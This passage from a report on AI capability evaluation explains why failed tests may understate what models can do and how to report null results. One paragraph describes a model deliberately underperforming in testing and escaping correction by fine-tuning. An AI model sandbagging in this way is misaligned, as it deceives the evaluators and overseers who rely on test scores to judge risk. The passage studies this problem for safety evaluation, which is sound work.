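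Limiting a model's compute can easily cause a false null result. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which many attackers could afford. One simulated attack in AISI's *More compute, more capability* would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

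Too few attempts can also hide a capability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a version of Claude Mythos broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, five attempts would all fail 17 percent of the time. An earlier version had never passed this simulation, but the later success doesn't show that the earlier null result was wrong, because the newer model may be more capable.

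### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

Evaluators still have no principled way to measure how hard they tried to elicit a capability, and no general method for using a failed search to set an upper limit on what a model can do.

Redwood Research separates two kinds of limit, which need different evidence. The first is a limit on what people could get a model to do. The evaluators stand in for an attacker, so the limit is reliable only to the extent that they have more skill and labour than the attacker would. A hundred full-time specialists may well outdo a lone attacker, but no team outdoes everyone who will work on an openly released model over the following years. For a model on the developer's own servers, Redwood Research proposes repeating the test as methods improve.

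The other limit is that a model that performed badly in testing, perhaps on purpose, might perform better in use. Developers can fine-tune it on some dangerous tasks and test it on others, hoping that training removes the underperformance on all of them. But with only ten tasks, five for training and five for testing, a model might underperform on just one of the test tasks, and training would never correct it. Training on human demonstrations also fails to reveal strategies that work for a model but wouldn't occur to a person.

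Some researchers think the gap between measured and available ability has narrowed for tasks that developers use in reinforcement learning, because such training rewards whatever approach works and so already elicits much of the ability. Evidence from software tasks supports this. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex, two elaborate programs for running coding models, with the simpler ones that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, normally uses. Neither gave a significant advantage. Claude Code scored higher with Opus 4.5 in about half of the resamples of the results, and Codex scored higher with GPT-5 in only 14.5 percent.

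Other tests found larger gaps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three such programs, known as scaffolds, on tasks that need web searches and file reading. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted smaller effects in more capable models, but the results contradicted this. AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones from extra tokens, although on a set of health questions every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget.

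Even if the gap has closed for coding, the argument doesn't apply to stated confidence. Moran and Whiting point out that standard training on checkable problems doesn't reward admitting uncertainty, so a confident guess always does at least as well. Unless developers reward accurate confidence directly, their training won't have elicited the model's ability to express it.

Evaluators can also use evidence other than test scores. METR judged that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk, based partly on the model's reasoning and on OpenAI's statements about training and elicitation. Such evidence can lower the probability that evaluators assign to a hidden ability before the test, but outsiders may have to take some of it on trust.

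### Reporting a null result

A useful report limits its claim to what the evaluator tested and gives readers what they need to estimate how often the test would miss the ability. For a test of stated confidence, it might contain the following:

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Under this protocol, stated confidence did not measurably separate right from wrong answers |
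| The protocol | Full prompt, confidence from 0 to 100 after the answer, greedy decoding, parser for digits only |
| The result and its uncertainty | AUROC 0.51 on 262 right and 262 wrong answers, 95 percent interval 0.46 to 0.56 |
| Lost replies | 12 further replies without a readable number |
| Statistical power | 99 percent for a true AUROC of 0.60, 33 percent for 0.53 |
| Power of the prompt | Unknown; no positive control |
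| Effort | Three prompts, chosen before testing and all reported |
| Methods not tried | Expected values, reasoning before the report, fine-tuning |

The entry for the power of the prompt will often be "unknown", and readers should see that.

Safety tests also need a definition of a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt, and Kaur warns that counting it as a hundred greatly overstates the evidence. Similar prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a test has 520 prompts in groups of ten variations, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

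The other detail is an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of 520 independent prompts produces a harmful reply, the true rate for such prompts could still be as high as 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A reader told only that no harmful replies were observed can't calculate this limit without knowing the number of trials. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact counts of both failures and trials.
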